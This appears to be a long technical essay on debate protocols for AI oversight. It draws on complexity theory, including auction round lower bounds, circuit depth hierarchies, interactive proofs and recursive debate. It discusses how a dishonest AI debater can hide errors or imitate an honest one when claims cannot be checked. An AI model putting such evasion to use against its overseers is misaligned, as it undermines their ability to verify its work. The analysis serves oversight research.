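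The judge can limit the loss from a poor proposal by requiring prices with each one. In the market with two items, suppose both debaters propose giving one item to the second bidder, for a welfare of 2. Prices of 1.5 prove that no allocation is worth more than 3.5, so the proposal's ratio is at most 1.75, even though nobody has found the allocation worth 3. If the debaters can work out which bundle each bidder would buy at given prices, they can compute the best prices in polynomial time. If the bidders are also subadditive, Feige's method then gives an allocation worth at least half of the bound on average, so the debaters can reach a ratio of about 2 and prove it without finding the optimum. But working out the best bundle at given prices can itself be NP-hard, even for a bidder whose valuation has a short description.

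Dishonest bidders are a different problem. Suppose that Ana and Ben now value the bundles in the two proposals as follows:

| | Alice's proposal | Bob's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 9 |

Bob should win. But if Ana reports 10 instead of 5, the totals become 12 for Alice's proposal and 9 for Bob's, so the judge chooses Alice's. Ana gains 2, and welfare falls by 2. Bidders can also block a valid proof by falsely rejecting it.

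Nisan and Segal describe a remedy, first proposed by Reichelstein, that pays each bidder the sum of the values the others report for the chosen allocation. If Ana is honest, she gets a bundle worth 3 and a payment of 6, or 9 in total. If she exaggerates, she gets a bundle worth 5 and a payment of 2, or 7 in total. Each bidder's total equals the welfare of the allocation, so nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. This works only if bidders accept money as compensation for a worse bundle.

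With n bidders, these payments add up to n − 1 times the welfare. To recover the cost, the judge can charge each bidder a fee equal to the best welfare the others could have achieved without them. Finding each fee takes another debate, about the market without that bidder. A million bidders would require a million extra debates, but these could all run at the same time, so they wouldn't add any rounds.

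A judge who can't reach the bidders can't check what the debaters claim about them. Suppose Alice says that Ben wants A, and Bob says that Ben doesn't. Whichever debater is wrong can argue exactly as they would if they were right. The judge may therefore see the same transcript whether or not Ben wants A, and must give the wrong verdict in one of the two cases. More rounds don't help, because the dishonest debater can keep imitating an honest one.

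The judge also needs access to every bidder. Even in the version where the judge asks only one question, that question may have to go to any of them, depending on whose value the debaters dispute. If the judge can reach everyone except Ben, a debater can invent a value for Ben's bundle without being caught.

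## Which assumptions of the lower bound a debate breaks, and when they return

Two debaters who know every bidder's valuation can settle an auction in two rounds, while the bidders themselves would need many. The debate differs from the auction in several ways, and only some of them reduce the number of rounds. The table changes one assumption at a time, in a market of a million bidders who each want one item and may write 20 bits per round.

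| Change | Does the lower bound on rounds survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every bidder sees all the lists | No | The bidders can announce the best allocation in one round |
| Bidders write one at a time | Yes, if every turn counts as a round | A turn is a round in which everyone else stays silent |
| Bidders pursue their own interests | Yes | The bound covers every way of choosing messages |
| The referee only has to check an allocation | No, if someone who knows all the lists proposes it | Each bidder answers yes or no |
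| Messages can have any length | No | Each bidder sends the whole list |
| Bidders have limited computing power | Yes | The bound holds even for bidders with unlimited power |

### Who knows what

If every bidder sees all the lists, the proof of the lower bound fails, because a bidder can then find the hidden block. The bidders can also all work out the same best allocation, using an agreed rule to break ties, and each write down the item they will receive. The referee then has the best allocation after one round, even though everyone still writes at once and in 20 bits.

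Only two parties share the information in a debate, so they also need long messages. At 20 bits per round, Alice would take a million rounds to write out an allocation for a million bidders. The short auction debates therefore drop both the assumption of private inputs and the assumption of limited bandwidth. Long messages alone would be enough, but the referee would then have to read up to a trillion bits of lists and find the allocation without help. An informed debater reduces the reading to 20 million bits.

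Debate experiments often give both debaters the same information. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for instance, both read the full source text, while the judge sees only the transcript.

### Taking turns and taking sides

The bound still applies when bidders speak in turn. If only one bidder writes in each round, the others are sending empty messages, which the blackboard model allows. One step of Alon and colleagues' proof does need simultaneous messages, but bidders who take turns can learn from earlier messages only by using more rounds. For example, a million bidders could take turns, each claiming the first free item on their list. This serves at least half as many bidders as the best allocation, because if a bidder served in the best allocation gets nothing here, another bidder has taken their item. Each bidder writes only once, but the protocol takes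 a million rounds.

Debaters can speak at the same time or in turn. In doubly-efficient debate, both sides write at the same time. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements to remove any advantage from speaking order, though they warned that the game might become noisier or harder to learn. In the auction, the debate is short whether Alice and Bob present their proposals simultaneously or in turn.

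Opposed interests don't by themselves reduce the number of rounds needed either. The lower bound applies to every strategy bidders could use to choose a message from their own list, the board and some coin flips, including selfish ones. Bidders with private lists and opposed interests therefore can't achieve more in r rounds than the best cooperative protocol. Opposed interests help debaters only because each can see the other's errors.

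Checking an allocation takes one round, but someone has to propose it first. If the bidders have to find it themselves, the lower bound applies to their search. Someone who knows all the lists can propose it immediately, so the reduction in rounds also comes from shared information.

### Many agents with separate logs

The assumption of private information returns when an overseer has to question many AI agents about things that only they know. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and wants each to review a file it didn't help write. Each agent has a private log showing which of 10,000 files it could review. This is the same matching problem as the auction, with agents as bidders and files as items. If each agent may send only a few bits per round, the auction's lower bounds apply, and two debaters who haven't seen the logs can't help.

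But each agent's list of suitable files takes only 10,000 bits, and all the lists together take 12.5 megabytes, so the overseer can collect them. The number of rounds matters only if the private information is too large to copy or must stay confidential.

Even then, many questions need only one round. To find out whether any agent has contacted a certain server, the overseer can ask all the agents at once and get a yes or no from each. More rounds help when one answer determines the next question. Suppose a document passed through ten agents in a known order, and each renamed it. Each agent's log lists a thousand documents with their old and new names. The overseer can follow the document with ten questions, one per round. This is pointer chasing, so saving a single round means reading about a thousand more entries in the worst case.

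If Alice and Bob have read all the logs, they can use cross-examination instead. That takes two rounds and one lookup in an agent's log, even if the document has passed through a thousand agents.

### Two debaters with half the evidence each

Alon and colleagues left open whether their bound, or the older one for a single round, still holds when two players each know half of the bidders' lists. Neither holds if each player may write 20 bits for every bidder they represent. Each player can then write down an allocation that serves as many of their own bidders as possible, and the referee carries out the larger of the two. One of the players represents at least half of the bidders served by the best overall allocation, so the ratio is at most 2 after one round. By contrast, a million separate bidders who each send 20 bits can't get the ratio much below 1,000 in one round. This argument doesn't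 show how many rounds the two players need for a ratio below 2.

Dividing the evidence does more harm to debaters' ability to expose errors. Suppose Alice has read 1,000 files that Bob can't see, and she gives the judge a one-sentence summary of each. One summary is false. If Bob had read the files, he would point to the false summary and the judge would open one file. Since he hasn't, he can only guess. If the judge opens 100 files at random, the chance of finding the error is 10%, and reaching 95% takes 950 files. Extra rounds improve these odds only if Alice contradicts herself or something Bob knows, so the judge may need to open many files instead of one. Letting Bob read the files before the debate solves the problem.

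### Workers who each read a small part

A different limit applies when everyone can see the evidence but it is too long for any one reader. An overseer might split a log among many AI workers, have other workers read their reports, and continue until one worker gives the answer. Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang (2018), in *Shuffles and Circuits*, proved a minimum number of levels for this process. In their model, each worker receives at most s bits and sends messages to workers on later levels. For many questions about N bits, such as whether any of them is a 1, the number of levels is at least log N / log s, rounded up. This holds even with unlimited computing power and workers.

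| Length of the log in bits | Levels if each worker reads 1,000 bits | Levels if each worker reads 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 2 |

If the log has a billion bits and each worker can read 1,000 bits, a million workers read the log, 1,000 read their reports, and one reads the final 1,000 reports.

The bound is not obvious, because a worker can learn from a report that doesn't arrive. A worker who reads s reports, each based on s bits, may therefore depend on more than s² bits. Roughgarden and colleagues give an example with workers who can receive only two bits each. Three of them watch three bits arranged in a circle, one worker for each pair of neighbours. A worker sends a 1 if it sees a 0 followed by a 1, and otherwise sends nothing. Exactly one worker sends a 1 if the three bits differ, and none does if they are all the same.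 The supervisor can therefore use a single incoming slot for all three workers, and a second slot for another group of three. After two levels, the supervisor's report can depend on six bits instead of four. With a third level, the workers can answer a question that depends on nine bits, which is more than 2³ = 8.

The proof handles silence by describing each worker's situation with a polynomial in the input bits. An input bit x has degree 1. To express that a worker receives a particular combination of s messages, including silences, one multiplies s polynomials from the level before. The degree therefore grows by a factor of at most s per level, and after r levels it is at most sʳ. The polynomial

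1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_N)

equals 1 if at least one bit is a 1, and 0 otherwise. It has degree N, and no polynomial of lower degree gives the right answer on every input. So sʳ must be at least N.

Some questions are harder because their input is larger. Deciding whether a network of n accounts is connected takes one bit of input for every pair of accounts, so the bound becomes roughly 2 log n / log s. For a billion accounts and workers who read 1,000 bits, this gives six levels. The bound is much weaker if the workers flip coins and may err a third of the time. According to *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020), the 2018 proof then gives a degree of about n^(1/3), which implies one level in the same example if we ignore constant factors.

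With unlimited workers, the general bound can't be improved, because log N / log s levels are enough for every question. But the protocol that achieves this needs a separate team for each of the 2^N possible inputs. With a realistic number of workers, some questions may need more levels. Proving this for a problem solvable in polynomial time would settle a famous open question about circuits.

Two debaters who have read the whole log can answer much faster. If Alice claims that a billion entries contain no sign of sabotage, Bob can point to one suspicious entry, and the judge reads only that. Similarly, Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can settle the holiday question in two rounds, while dividing the search among helpers takes a number of levels that grows logarithmically with the number of destinations. But the debaters must already have found the entry or the destination. If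 each debater is itself a team of workers with limited reading capacity, it still needs the full number of levels to prepare.

### Claims that nobody can check

A shared view of the evidence helps the judge only if some of the debaters' claims can be tested. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that nobody reveals. Whichever debater is wrong can argue exactly like an honest one, so more rounds don't help, just as they don't help the judge who can't reach Ben.

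Economists have found that uncheckable advice can still be useful if the advisers care about the decision itself. Suppose a minister asks two advisers how much to spend on a dam. Both know the right amount, but one would always like to spend a little more and the other a little less. A lie could then lead to a budget that the liar dislikes too. Krishna and Morgan (2001) proved in *A Model of Expertise* that consulting a second adviser after the first always helps if the two lean in opposite directions, and never helps if they lean the same way. Neither case reveals everything, but if the advisers are opposed, allowing a rebuttal can let the minister learn the full truth. An extra round can therefore be valuable even though the minister can't check the advice. However, debaters who care only about winning don't share the advisers' reason to avoid a bad decision.

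The number of speakers can also matter. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), AI agents commit to answers in turn, each after seeing the earlier answers. They present evidence only if they disagree, and they do so over a fixed number of rounds. Under the assumptions of one theorem, which covers an even number of agents, all of them give the true answer in equilibrium.

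### Two facts out of five

When a judge can check facts but has time for only a few, the rules of the debate matter more than its length. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a listener who must choose between two options. Each of five facts favours one of the options, and the right choice is the one that most of the facts favour. Two debaters know all five facts and argue for opposite options. Each can reveal only facts that favour their own option, and the listener has time for only two facts in total.

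There are 32 possible combinations of facts. For the first three formats in the table, Glazer and Rubinstein found the rule that produces the fewest wrong choices:

| Format | Rounds | Wrong choices in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One debater shows two facts | 1 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one fact at once | 1 | 5 |
| One debater shows a fact, then the other shows one | 2 | 3 |
| One debater lists three facts, then the other refutes one | 2 | 0 |

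With one speaker, the best rule divides the five facts into two groups, facts 1 to 3 and facts 4 and 5. The speaker wins by showing two favourable facts from the same group. A speaker with at least three favourable facts can always do this, so they never lose when they should win. The rule fails only in the four cases where the speaker has exactly two favourable facts, both in the same group. When both debaters speak at once, the best rule leaves ten cases in which each side wins half the time, so it makes five wrong choices on average.

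When the debaters speak in turn, the best rule accepts only certain replies. If the first debater shows fact 1, the second wins only by showing fact 2. A reply with fact 4 doesn't count, even though all the facts are equally important, because the second debater would have shown fact 2 if possible. The listener therefore learns about both fact 2 and fact 4 from that one reply.

People seem to judge arguments in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has shown that one channel was better on Tuesday, and the student can reply with evidence from Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% thought Wednesday was the stronger reply, although both days are equally relevant.

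The last format never fails. The first debater lists three facts and claims they are all favourable, without showing any of them. The second debater wins by showing that one of them isn't. This format takes two rounds, like the format with three wrong choices, but one debater may now make claims without proving them. The same rule works for 1,001 facts, where the first debater lists 501 and the listener still checks only one. This depends on shared information, because an opponent who doesn't know the facts can't tell which of the 501 to challenge.

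*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) applies similar ideas to debates between AI systems. In the paper's example, a politician asks two economists for four historical examples each and verifies all eight. Both sides can always find four examples, so their existence proves nothing. The politician can instead set up the debate as a game that indicates which economist had more examples to choose from.

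### When extra stages help the expert

Longer exchanges about checkable facts don't always favour the judge. In *Long Persuasion Games*, Forges and Koessler (2006) analyse an example in which an expert knows which of two equally likely states is true and a decision maker chooses one of five actions. Each cell of the table gives the expert's payoff first and the decision maker's second.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
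|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 10 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 9 | 5, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 10 | 6, 0 |

If the expert can't prove anything, the decision maker takes action 3 however long they talk. Suppose instead that the expert can send one message, with or without proof of the state. In one equilibrium, the expert always proves the state. The decision maker then gets 10, and the expert gets 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. In another equilibrium, the expert stays silent sometimes in state 1 and always in state 2. This gives the expert 2 in both states, the most a single message allows, and the decision maker 7.5 on average.

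With three stages, the expert can get an average of 3 in both states:

1. The expert gives a hint, without proof, that is correct three times out of four. If the hint points to state 2, the decision maker takes action 2 and the conversation ends.
2. If the hint points to state 1, the two of them toss a coin by each naming one of two letters at the same time. If the letters match, the decision maker takes action 4.
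3. If the letters differ, the expert proves the true state, and the decision maker takes the best action for it.

A hint at state 2 always gives the expert 3. A hint at state 1 gives, with equal probability, 4 or 2 if state 1 is true and 5 or 1 if state 2 is true, so it also averages 3. The expert therefore gains nothing by changing how often the hint is correct. The coin toss works only because both sides speak at once. If one side named a letter first, the other could choose the result.

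The decision maker gets about 8.3 on average from this longer conversation, compared with 7.5 from the expert's preferred single message and 10 from immediate proof. An overseer who can demand proof at the start would therefore do worse by allowing the two extra stages.

Two rivals may also reveal information gradually if the rules restrict what they can disclose. *Long Information Design* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2022) studies two parties with opposite preferences who repeatedly disclose public information to one decision maker. They make all their disclosures in a single period when nothing restricts them, but with restrictions there may be no limit to the number of periods in which they reveal something new.

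Koessler and colleagues also considered two sellers who demonstrate their products to a buyer. The buyer learns more if each seller has one fixed time to disclose information than if they can keep responding to each other. The buyer learns most when the sellers speak one after the other and the seller the buyer initially favoured goes last.

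## Lower bounds that do apply to debate rounds

A debate with too few rounds can fail just because the judge can't read all the evidence, even if both debaters have read it. The auction's lower bound doesn't apply to such debaters.

### An archive with a million documents

Suppose an archive has 100 folders, with 100 subfolders in each folder and 100 documents in each subfolder. Some of the million documents contain a warning. Alice claims that at least one folder has a warning in every subfolder, and Bob denies it. Both have read the whole archive, but the judge has time to open only one document.

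If the debaters speak in turn, they can settle the dispute in three rounds. Alice names a folder, Bob names one of its subfolders, and Alice names a document in that subfolder. The judge opens the document, and Alice wins if it contains a warning. Each message takes seven bits.

With two rounds, one message has to be about a hundred times longer. Alice can name a folder and one document from each of its 100 subfolders, and Bob then picks one of these documents for the judge to open. Alice has 100 × 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰² possible messages, so each takes 672 bits.

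No other two-round debate in which Alice starts can use fewer bits. For each of the 10²⁰² choices of 100 documents, imagine an archive in which only those documents contain warnings. Alice is right about all of these archives. If the same message won for her in two of them, it would also win in a third archive where only the documents chosen for both contain warnings, because any document the judge opens there looks the same as in at least one of the two. But Alice is wrong about the third archive, so she needs a different winning message for every choice. By a similar argument, Bob needs 665 bits if he starts instead.

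Another way to save the round is to give the judge more time. Alice names a folder, Bob names a subfolder, and the judge opens all 100 documents in it. Dropping a round therefore requires either more writing or more reading.

Michael Sipser studied archives of this kind in 1983, with n documents, d levels and about n^(1/d) choices at each level. He described them as circuits with an OR gate for each "there is" and an AND gate for each "for every", so each level becomes one layer of gates. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that an equivalent circuit with d − 1 layers needs exp(n^Ω(1/d)) gates. A debate in which the two sides write m bits has at most 2^m transcripts, so it corresponds to a circuit of roughly that size with one layer per round. About log n bits are enough with d rounds, but with d − 1 rounds the debaters must write at least n^Ω(1/d) bits, or the judge must open a similarly large number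 of documents.

Håstad's theorem implies that there is an *oracle*, a table the judge can use only by looking up entries, relative to which every level of the polynomial hierarchy differs from the next. In debates about that oracle, each extra round lets the judge decide more problems. This lower bound on debate rounds needs no unproved assumption.

### Removing layers from a circuit

Håstad's proof removes one layer at a time, much as round elimination removes rounds. Its tool is the *random restriction*, which fills in most of the archive at random and leaves a few entries open:

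1. Take the two lowest layers of the circuit, for example an OR of many small ANDs that each look at a few entries. Once most entries are fixed, a short series of lookups almost always settles what the OR outputs.
2. Such a series of lookups can also take the form of an AND of small ORs. If the next layer up consists of AND gates, the two AND layers merge, and the circuit has one layer fewer.
3. The archive loses a level too, but what remains is a smaller archive of the same kind.
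4. After enough repetitions, the circuit has shrunk to a short series of lookups, while the archive still has a level left. A few lookups can't tell whether any of a large number of documents contains a warning.

The method of filling in entries must suit the archive's structure. If each document independently had an even chance of containing a warning, nearly every subfolder would contain one, and the debaters would have nothing left to dispute. Håstad therefore filled in whole blocks of entries in a coordinated way.

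| | Round elimination for the auction | Random restrictions for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| What disappears | The first round of messages | The layer closest to the evidence |
| Why the protocol can spare it | Nobody knows which block to describe | The random entries already settle most small checks |
| What remains | A smaller auction | A smaller archive |
| Who lacks information | The bidders | The judge |

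The last row explains why one bound applies to debate and the other doesn't. Håstad's argument lets both debaters know every document.

Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015) proved in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* that the archive doesn't have to be specially designed, a question his theorem had left open. For a slight variant of Sipser's problem, they showed that a circuit with one layer too few and fewer than exponentially many gates gives the right answer on at most a fraction 1/2 + n^(−Ω(1/d)) of all archives, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

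The proof needs random fillings that together produce a completely random archive, but each filling must be coordinated so that the problem doesn't become trivial. To meet both requirements, the proof can replace an entire block of open entries with a single new variable, so that they all later get the same value. This implies that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ relative to a random oracle with probability 1.

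None of this proves that the levels differ for ordinary questions, where the judge sees the full question and the difficulty lies in computing the answer. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if they were equal, the judge could settle any debate with a fixed number of rounds without the debaters. Results relative to a random oracle also don't always hold for ordinary questions. For example, interactive proofs with polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in PSPACE, but not relative to a random oracle. However, as Rossman and colleagues note, Ronald Book proved that if the hierarchy collapsed relative to a random oracle, it would also collapse for ordinary questions. Their theorem rules out a collapse relative to a random oracle, so Book's result can't be used to prove one for ordinary questions.

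### One AI and random challenges

An overseer with only one AI, which complexity theorists call a *prover*, can replace Bob with random challenges. László Babai and Shlomo Moran showed that extra rounds then add much less, because one random challenge from the overseer and one reply from the prover can replace any fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the prover sends a 20-bit claim, the judge picks a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A false claim survives one challenge with probability at most 1/2. To save a message, the judge can send 40 independent random challenges first, and the prover can then send the claim and all 40 answers together. Any particular false claim survives all 40 challenges with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. There are only 2²⁰ possible claims, so the probability that any false claim survives is at most 2⁻²⁰. Seeing the challenges early therefore hardly helps a dishonest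 prover.

If more rounds follow, the two sides have to play them for every challenge, so each round removed multiplies the length of the messages. Goldreich (2026) gives the total length in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*. If the prover originally sends p bits over r rounds, each with a challenge and a reply, it sends O(p)^r bits after the collapse, and the judge checks O(p)^r transcripts. For p = 1,000 and ignoring constants, that is a million bits for two rounds and a billion for three. The total stays polynomial only if r is fixed. With polynomially many rounds, one prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE.

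The judge's coin flips can start out secret. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) recounts a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser that replaces secret coin flips with public ones by adding two rounds. So every problem with a one-prover proof that takes a fixed number of rounds is in the class AM, which lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But an honest AI may not be able to carry out the public-coin version, because the conversion doesn't preserve the prover's efficiency (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*).

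### Why the collapse fails for debate

Bob chooses his objection based on Alice's claim, so the judge can't announce it in advance. If Alice writes out a million steps and one is wrong, 40 random checks find the error with probability 0.004%, whereas Bob points directly to it.

For example, suppose there are thousands of holiday destinations, and each has one serious flaw that no other shares. For any list of 40 objections, Alice can name a destination that none of them applies to. But if Bob could speak after her, he could defeat any destination she named by pointing out its flaw.

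If some other method reduced all debates with a fixed number of rounds to two rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Complexity theorists don't expect this, and the archive results rule out a large family of methods. Babai and Moran's collapse works for any judge, including one who consults an oracle, but a collapse for debates can't be that general because it would contradict Håstad's theorem.

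The hierarchy of debate rounds depends on the debaters hearing each other. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, cite a theorem of Feige and Kilian about a judge who questions two opposing provers in private. In this setting, one round of simultaneous questions and answers is enough for all of PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

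In theory, paying the prover can replace the opponent. Suppose the judge wants to know what share of a very large number of cases have some feature. The prover states a share s, the judge checks one random case, and the payment is 1 − (s − y)², where y is 1 if the case has the feature and 0 otherwise. The expected payment is highest when s is the true share, so a prover who maximises it tells the truth. If the true share is 60%, for example, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 50% earns 0.75.

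Musatov and Potapov's results on proofs of this kind, together with a theorem of Toda, imply that one message from a perfectly rational prover can settle everything that debates with a fixed number of rounds can. But the incentive may be tiny. With 2¹⁰⁰ cases, miscounting by one case changes the expected payment in the example by 2⁻²⁰⁰, far too little for an AI system to learn from.

### A judge who samples the evidence

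The collapse adds manageable overhead if the judge can read the entire input, but large overhead if the judge can read only a small part of it. In the second case, researchers have proved lower bounds on the number of rounds, even with one prover. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, a prover who has read the entire input tries to convince the judge that it has some property. The judge may accept an input that almost has the property, but must usually reject any input that differs from every input that has it in at least, say, 1% of its bits.

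Goldreich presents a lower bound that Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson proved in 2013. It begins with a single exchange, in which the judge sends a random challenge, the prover replies with p bits, and the judge reads q bits of an n-bit input.

1. For any given challenge, the judge accepts if some reply and some pattern in the q bits lead to acceptance. This condition is an OR of at most 2^(p+q) small ANDs, much like the bottom of the circuits in Håstad's proof.
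2. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into n bits. Some generators fool every OR of this size, so that it accepts their outputs about as often as truly random strings. The seed needs only about (p + q)² log n bits.
3. Let the property be "this string is an output of the generator". The judge has to accept the outputs and reject most random strings, because most random strings are far from every output. But the ORs can't tell the two apart.

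The seed must therefore be nearly as long as the input, so p + q is at least of order √(n / log n).

For more rounds, the proof uses Babai and Moran's collapse as a form of round elimination. A protocol with r rounds and short messages would give one with a single round and messages of O(p)^r bits, which the first part of the proof has already ruled out if they are too short. This gives

p^r · q = Ω(√(n / log n))

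for any fixed r and public challenges. For an input of a trillion bits, of which the judge reads 100, and ignoring constants, the prover must send about 1,600 bits with one round, 40 with two and 12 with three. The bound weakens quickly because the collapse makes the messages so much longer.

Gur and Rothblum (2017) proved in *A Hierarchy Theorem for Interactive Proofs of Proximity* that more rounds can reduce the time the judge needs. They found a single problem for which, for every fixed r, the judge can finish in time t = n^O(1/r) with O(r²) rounds but needs time at least t¹⁰⁰ with r rounds. With polylogarithmically many rounds, polylogarithmic time is enough.

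*On Locally Verifiable Proofs of Proximity* (Gur, 2017) gives a protocol for deciding whether the number of ones in a string is divisible by 3. The judge can read the string only through an encoding that spreads each bit over many entries. For a million bits and r = 3, the protocol adds up remainders in groups of 100, which gives 10,000 remainders, then 100, then one. The prover and the judge then work back from the final remainder to the string. At each layer, they replace a claim about one entry of that layer's encoding with a claim about a random entry of the encoding of the layer below. This takes O(r) rounds for each of the r layers, or O(r²) in total. Finally, the judge checks the last claim against the actual encoding of the string.

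The number 3 matters because the encoding uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each entry can therefore show whether certain bits have an odd or even sum, but this gives little information about remainders after division by 3. The judge could use a simpler protocol to find out whether the number of ones is even, but Gur doesn't know how to prove a matching lower bound for that question.

The theorem also limits how much anyone can improve on Babai and Moran's collapse. Their method treats the original judge as a *black box*, meaning the new judge may run the old one's procedure on different messages but doesn't otherwise examine the input. Gur and Rothblum show that the collapse's overhead is close to the lowest possible for black-box methods. This limit doesn't apply to protocols with quantum messages. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Wood, 2026) shows how to compress any quantum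 protocol with public challenges from r rounds to three, with overhead that grows only polynomially in r.

These limits apply to an overseer with one AI, and adding a second debater can avoid them. Suppose a circuit of depth 1,600 can check whether a trillion-bit log has some property. Two debaters can work down through the circuit in 1,600 one-bit turns, after which the judge reads 1,601 bits and knows for certain whether the log has the property. With one AI, the best general protocols for shallow circuits require the judge to read about a million bits of the log and receive about a million more from the AI, ignoring smaller factors. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient protocol with one AI can do much better for all such properties, however many rounds it uses.

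Some properties have too little structure for rounds to help a single prover. Wood proves that for almost every property shared by 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, the number of bits read plus the number sent must be proportional to n, however many rounds there are.

### Fewer rounds for deep circuits

For a deep circuit, descending takes many rounds and cross-examination requires a very long message. Kol and Raz found a protocol that uses few rounds and short messages. Two opposed provers know the input x to a circuit with s gates and depth d, and at least one of them is honest. The judge knows the circuit but not x, and can look up one random entry of an encoding of x. In each round, the judge questions both provers in private and both reply.

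With r rounds, they need to exchange d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a polylogarithmic factor in s. For a circuit of depth one million, and leaving out that factor, this comes to:

| Rounds | Bits exchanged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |

The figures follow the same arithmetic as a search. Dividing the remaining layers into 100 parts at each step finds one layer among a million in three steps. An honest prover needs only polynomial time in s. By comparison, Berger and colleagues note that the single-prover protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum needs a number of rounds proportional to the depth.

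The table gives upper bounds, and Kol and Raz don't prove that any of this communication is necessary. They explain why a strong lower bound would be a major result. Suppose two offices each hold half of x and together take the judge's place. The same protocol works, because the offices can compute any entry of the encoding by exchanging a single number. Proving that a function needs more than polylogarithmic communication in one round of this kind would therefore prove that it lies outside NC, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve. If the function can be computed in polynomial time, this would settle a famous open question by showing that some efficient computations can't be sped up drastically by running them in parallel.

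### Evidence split between two offices

Dividing the evidence between two offices reintroduces private inputs, this time on the judge's side. In 1986, László Babai, Peter Frankl and János Simon defined a hierarchy of debates for this setting. Both debaters know all the evidence and take turns writing messages that both offices can read. After the last message, each office accepts or rejects based on its own half of the evidence.

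Suppose each office has a log of who entered its building each day. Alice claims that there was a day when nobody entered both buildings. She names the day, Bob names a person, and after these two short messages each office can settle the question by looking that person up in its own log.

Other questions need far longer messages, no matter how many rounds the debaters use, which follows from counting the possible debates. If each office holds n bits and the debaters write c bits in total, there are at most 2^c transcripts. Each office needs a rule for whether to accept each transcript given each of its 2^n possible inputs, which allows at most 2^(2^(n+c+1)) different debates. But there are 2^(2^(2n)) different yes-or-no questions about the two halves, so almost all of them require c to be at least n − 1. If each office held a million bits, the debaters would have to write nearly a million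 bits for almost all of these questions.

Such a question is hard to name. When Mika Göös, Toniann Pitassi and Thomas Watson mapped these classes in 2015, nobody could prove that any explicitly described question lies outside even the second level, where debates have two short messages. Håstad's method doesn't apply here because it relies on a judge who looks at only a few entries. Each office can read its entire half and compute anything from it, so its final check doesn't become simple when most of the entries are filled in at random. An overseer whose evidence is split in this way may need many rounds for some natural question, but known methods can't prove this.

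### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) time for some fixed ε > 0. Many results about the difficulty of computational problems relied on it. The refutation doesn't affect the archive theorems, the round hierarchy of Gur and Rothblum, the lower bound that Goldreich presents or the counting argument for two offices, because they limit what a judge can find out from a few lookups or short messages without assuming that any problem is hard to compute. It also doesn't disprove the conjecture that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ, since 3-SAT may still take more than polynomial time.

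*Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) refuted a related hypothesis, that no proof system with a fixed number of rounds could show that a logical formula with n variables has no solution in much less than the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every assignment. Its proof system uses a single message of about 2^(n/2) bits. For 100 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ bits, compared with about 10³⁰ steps to try every assignment. The prover sends a polynomial that summarises the formula's values on many assignments, and the judge tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so this test almost certainly exposes a false summary.

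Williams also found a three-message protocol for quantified formulas, which describe debates whose moves are single bits. A debate with 60 such moves has about 10¹⁸ possible courses. One prover can establish the correct winner in about 2⁴⁰ (10¹²) steps. The protocol therefore reduces a long debate to three messages and needs no opponent, but the messages are still exponentially long.

The refutation does affect the cryptographic assumption behind the limit for a single prover and shallow circuits. As Wood states it, the assumption is that shallow circuits can compute some pseudorandom generator that no attack running in 2^o(k) time can break, where k is the seed length. If the generator's circuit has O(k) gates, an attacker can express whether any seed produces a given output as a 3-SAT problem with O(k) variables, which the new algorithms solve in 2^o(k) time. The assumption can now hold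 only for generators with larger circuits.

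## Recursive oversight: what each level of decomposition costs

An overseer can't judge a large research project or software change all at once, but debaters can repeatedly break it into smaller parts until they reach one a person can check. Each level of decomposition adds only two rounds, but it can multiply the number of questions that need human judgment, because a dishonest debater gets another chance to hide an error.

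### One branch at a time

In *recursive debate*, Alice splits a claim into q sub-claims that support it. Bob picks one, Alice splits that into q smaller claims, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The number of splits is the *depth* d. With q = 10 and d = 4, the full argument has 10⁴ = 10,000 final claims, but one debate reaches only one of them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the deployed program uses a different version. The judge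 then only has to look up which version is installed.

### Errors that nobody can find

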